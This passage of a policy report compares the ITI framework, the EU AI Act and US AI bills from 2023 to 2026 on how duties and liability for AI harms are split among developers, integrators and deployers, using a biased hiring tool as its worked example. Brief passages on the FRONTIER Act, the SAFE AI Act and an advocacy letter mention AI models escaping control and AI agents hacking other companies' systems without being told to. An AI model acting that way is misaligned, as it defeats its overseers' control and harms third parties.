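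Compensation would be harder to get, because the Product Liability Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and would not normally cover a lost interview. She would have to rely on other law, most likely by bringing a claim against the employer under national rules on sex discrimination. The software firm might be fined for the same fault, but she would get none of the money. EU law therefore clearly assigns the duty to prevent the problem but does much less to settle which of the three companies should compensate her.

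### ITI's practices and the EU's duties

The table compares ITI's seven practices, and its idea of auditability, with the closest duties in the AI Act.

| ITI's practice | Closest EU duty | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks and impacts | Providers manage the risks of high-risk systems; some deployers assess the impact on fundamental rights | ITI's advice covers more deployers |
| Test frontier models before release | Providers evaluate models with systemic risks and test them against attack | The EU defines the category by law |
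| Share documentation along the value chain | Model providers inform companies that build on their models; original providers help new ones | The EU specifies what companies must share |
| Explain and disclose the use of AI | Deployers tell people that a high-risk system helps to decide about them | The EU duty clearly covers job applicants |
| Use good training data | Providers of high-risk systems meet data standards and look for bias | The EU duty names bias |
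| Build in security | Providers of high-risk systems meet cybersecurity requirements | Little, apart from enforcement |
| Appoint risk officers and train staff | Providers and deployers support their staff's understanding of AI | The EU requires no risk officer |
| Keep records of risk assessments | Providers keep documentation; deployers keep logs | Regulators can demand the evidence |

ITI's framework and the EU's AI Act both place greater demands on high-risk uses and call for companies to share information with each other. The Commission also uses ITI's vocabulary in its answers on general-purpose models, where it calls for a good understanding of the models "along the entire AI value chain" (European Commission). A company that already follows ITI's practices would have done some of the work of complying with the Act.

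Apart from enforcement, the clearest difference is that ITI left lawmakers to decide what is high-risk, while the EU has a list. The software firm can therefore know in advance that its hiring tool is covered, but a list can miss new dangers and include harmless tools. The Act partly addresses this by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk, provided the company documents its reasons and registers the system. A tool that scores individual applicants would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

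The Act also ties a company's role to what it does with a system. Under Article 25, an employer that rebuilds a hiring tool can become the tool's provider even if the contract calls it a customer. ITI accepts that one company can hold several roles, but it would let companies settle most of the consequences in their contracts. The Act's approach makes it harder for a powerful seller to push responsibility onto others, but it can also surprise a buyer that has no legal department.

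### Duties without evidence

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Piernot and Ana Jankov argued that the organization legally required to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. One of their examples is a hiring filter that screens out a candidate. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, its settings or the score needed to pass. Suppliers also update their models, so a tool that an employer tested in the spring may behave differently in the fall.

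The Act only partly solves this problem. An employer must keep a system's logs, but only those under its control. Article 25 gives providers stronger rights to documentation and testing access, which would help the software firm more than the employer. Even the software firm may struggle, because its customers demand assurances that it can't get from the model's developer. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle". The new fines should help them, since a developer that refuses to agree terms will now be taking a legal risk.

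Deployers are to blame for some of the missing evidence. In another IAPP article, written before the postponement, an adviser to companies that use high-risk systems wrote that many of them dismissed the work as "the vendor's job". To be able to answer a rejected applicant, an employer should ask the software firm for version records and change logs before signing the contract, though a small employer may lack the bargaining power to get them. The AI Office may publish free model contract terms, but these are for contracts between providers and their suppliers, not the employer's contract with the software firm.

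## How US bills divide duties and liability, 2023 to 2026

Congress had passed none of the AI bills described in this section by early December 2026. The bills try to fill in the parts that ITI's framework left to lawmakers. The early bills mostly based duties on how companies use AI, but by 2026 the leading bills targeted a handful of very large developers.

### The Senate proposals of 2023 and Colorado's law

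On September 12, 2023, the day Strayer testified, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee met to discuss a blueprint for AI legislation by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Under the blueprint, companies doing high-risk AI development would need a license, and an independent body would oversee them. According to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Blumenthal also wanted AI companies to be liable when their products breach privacy, violate civil rights or endanger the public. Injured people could sue, the federal government could take enforcement action, and he hoped state attorneys general would also act. In his summary, he did not specify which company should pay when several had worked on the same product.

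Blumenthal responded to people who thought existing law was enough by saying that rules on airline and drug safety don't remove the need for rules on medical devices or cars. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show which AI harms lack a law. Strayer wanted lawmakers to find that out first.

Some industry executives were open to licensing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, with different levels of obligation for companies that develop AI and those that deploy it. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, was more cautious and suggested stricter licensing for services in high-risk sectors "when necessary".

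The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced with colleagues that November, was narrower and sorted systems by use. A system that helped decide who got a job, a loan or health care was "high-impact", and its deployer would have to report on it to the Commerce Department. Deployers of "critical-impact" systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure, would also have to assess risks and certify that they met testing standards. The developer's main duty was to give deployers the information they needed. Commerce could seek fines, but the bill gave injured people no new right to compensation. Deployers had most of the duties, which fit ITI's view that they know most about how a system is used. Oxman had welcomed the bill.

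Colorado split the duties more evenly in a May 2024 law. As passed, it required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, including hiring. Developers had to document their systems for deployers. Deployers had to assess the impact of each system, tell people about it and, after an unfavorable decision, explain the reasons and offer an appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not use it to sue for damages. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

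### Who pays: the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act

In 2025, senators proposed opposite rules on liability. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The shield would cover errors made when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses AI in serving a client. The U.S. Senate text would override state-law claims against a protected developer, except those involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. The professional would remain answerable to the client. This is fair if the disclosures let a doctor judge when to distrust the model, but no doctor can check the training data.

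Dick Durbin and Hawley went the other way in the AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), which they introduced on September 29, 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over the harm they cause. The full text, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, offers a claimant four grounds for a claim against a developer:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
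- It did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system failed to match an express promise that the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold it.

"Design" includes testing, fine-tuning and choosing the training data. To prove a bad design, the claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the risk. A developer that followed ITI's seven practices could use its records to argue that it took reasonable care. That argument would not help on the last ground, which applies even to a developer that "exercised all possible care".

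A system that breaks an applicable safety law counts as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. Complying with the law helps the developer's defense but doesn't guarantee that it succeeds.

The bill covers far more than the EU's Product Liability Directive. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury as well as physical injury and property damage. Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, whether or not it learns from data. ITI had complained about the same kind of breadth in the federal privacy bill.

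Deployers get much lighter treatment. A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. A modification is "substantial" only if it changes the system's purpose, function, design or use and the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Using a system as the developer intended never counts as a substantial modification. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the court must dismiss an innocent deployer from the case on request.

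Under the exception, which is important for small buyers, the deployer may owe whatever the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise impossible to hold to account. Durbin and Hawley's rule protects the victim, who had no say in choosing the supplier. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the developer, including legal costs, but this right is of little use against a bankrupt company. Careful buyers would therefore have a reason to prefer large, established suppliers, which could make it harder for start-ups to win customers.

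Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering their systems there, which should reduce the problem a little.

The bill would also make a clause in a developer's contract unenforceable if it waives a deployer's rights or unreasonably limits liability. Developers and deployers could therefore settle less by contract than under ITI's approach. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue, and states could adopt stronger protections.

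### The job applicant under the AI LEAD Act

The bill has no category for integrators, but this hardly matters in the job-screening example. The software firm designed and produced the screening tool, so it would be the tool's developer even though it built on someone else's model.

The applicant with the four-year career gap could argue that the firm carelessly trained the tool on old hiring records, and that a tool ignoring such gaps would have been a reasonable alternative. If the firm's own risk assessment had flagged the problem, it would be strong evidence for her. She would also have to prove her loss. Lost wages are a financial injury, but she was only refused an interview and might never have got the job. A group of rejected parents could show the pattern more easily than she could alone, though each would still need to show a loss.

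The developer of the general model would probably owe her nothing, unless the model itself was defective or the developer had been careless about its design or warnings. The employer used the tool as the software firm intended, so a court would normally dismiss the employer from the case. But if the software firm had gone bankrupt, the employer could owe her the full amount the firm would have owed. She could still bring a discrimination claim against the employer under Title VII.

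The bill would not require anyone to tell a job applicant that software had scored her application. But she would have four years to sue from the time she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, so the employer could not let the deadline pass simply by staying silent.

### The FRONTIER Act

In March 2026, a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act again proposed a duty of care for both developers and deployers, as described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The main House bill that year, however, put no duties on ordinary deployers.

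Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. Their narrower FRONTIER Act went to House committees on July 23 with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It omits the whistleblower protections that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found in the June draft.

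The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A developer in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
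| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

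The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether that framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. ITI's "auditability" involves neither kind of review. An auditor and a developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

Each violation of these duties can bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill has no separate fine for ignoring a verifier's recommendations, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Commerce could also suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation is willful, prison.

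The bill covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone develop a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A biased hiring tool falls well outside this definition, so neither the software firm nor the employer would ordinarily have duties under the bill.

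The FRONTIER Act starts with a model's computing power and its developer's finances, whereas Strayer had asked for AI to be judged by its use. The Act's approach makes sense because a model can escape control during testing, before any customer has chosen a use for it. ITI made a similar exception for frontier models in 2024.

Computing power is a rough measure of danger. A developer with more efficient methods could build an equally capable model below the bill's thresholds, which the Commerce Department can raise but not lower. It is also unclear whether an integrator that fine-tunes another company's frontier model could become a frontier developer itself, because the bill counts the computing used for both original training and later fine-tuning.

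The bill does not require developers to compensate victims. Victims could still sue under ordinary state law, but they usually could not sue a licensed verifier, which would be immune unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity may be needed to attract firms to a new and risky business, but it also means a careless verifier would face little penalty beyond losing its license.

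### Making frontier developers pay

Trahan has proposed handling liability in a separate bill. Her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act would combine safety duties with liability. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, 2026, with required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". The news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended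 actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies.

If an AI agent broke into a company's network without being told to, the developer would presumably have to pay for the damage. It is much less clear that the rejected applicant could use the same rule, because the tool did the job the software firm built it for, scoring applicants, even though it did that job badly.

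A model bill for states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, goes further. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. It would also rule out the defense that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Unlike most of the proposals in Congress, the bill names integrators, but it exempts them, along with deployers and end users. It would also void any contract that forces them to cover a frontier developer's losses. The exemption makes sense for a flaw inside a model that a customer can't see, but it is harder to justify for an integrator that removed the model's safeguards.

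### The White House accord

The White House chose a voluntary plan, which six developers signed in September 2026. The plan, which Duball described as self-regulatory, calls for "robust internal controls" and independent audits. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for the internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have standards to check against.

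The accord goes further than what ITI asked for in 2024, because outsiders would examine the companies. But a company that broke its promise would face no fine under the accord, and anyone the company had harmed would receive no compensation under it.

| Proposal | Who has the main duties | Who enforces them | Who would compensate a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Developers of high-risk AI | New oversight body, attorneys general and private lawsuits | "AI companies", with no division among them |
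| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Mostly deployers, by use | Commerce Department | Left to existing law |
| Colorado's law, as passed | Developers and deployers, by use | State attorney general | Left to existing law |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Attorneys general and private lawsuits | Developer; deployer if it changed or misused the system, or if the developer can't pay |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, by computing power and size | Commerce Department and attorneys general | Left to existing law |
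| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Federal government | Developer, for a model's unintended actions |
| White House accord | Six developers that signed | Nobody, by law | Left to existing law |

### State powers and ITI's position

Much of the debate in Congress has been about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

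The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

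The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban but dropped the time limit. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained that the bill preempted state law only on the subjects it regulated. States could still regulate deployers, protect children and enforce civil rights law. A state law on hiring tools would therefore survive, at least to the extent that it bound employers. In November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand even on catastrophic risk, though Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the full revised text was not yet public.

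The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue if companies adopt AI faster. The count shows a burden for firms that sell in every state. The budget estimate is much weaker evidence because it depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

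Consumer and safety groups want federal rules to set a minimum. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also asked Congress not to remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". The letter does not specify what the safety standards should require, which is the difficult part. Until Congress or an agency decides this, the case for letting states try different rules is fairly strong.

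On December 7, 2026, as the 120th Congress prepared to take office, ITI announced a frontier framework, shifting emphasis from its 2024 framework, which covered AI in general. The new framework promises a "unified" approach, which suggests one set of rules for the country. ITI has favored national rules before, notably on privacy. But the word "unified" alone doesn't settle whether ITI would accept a federal minimum, which would still require its members to follow every stricter state law.
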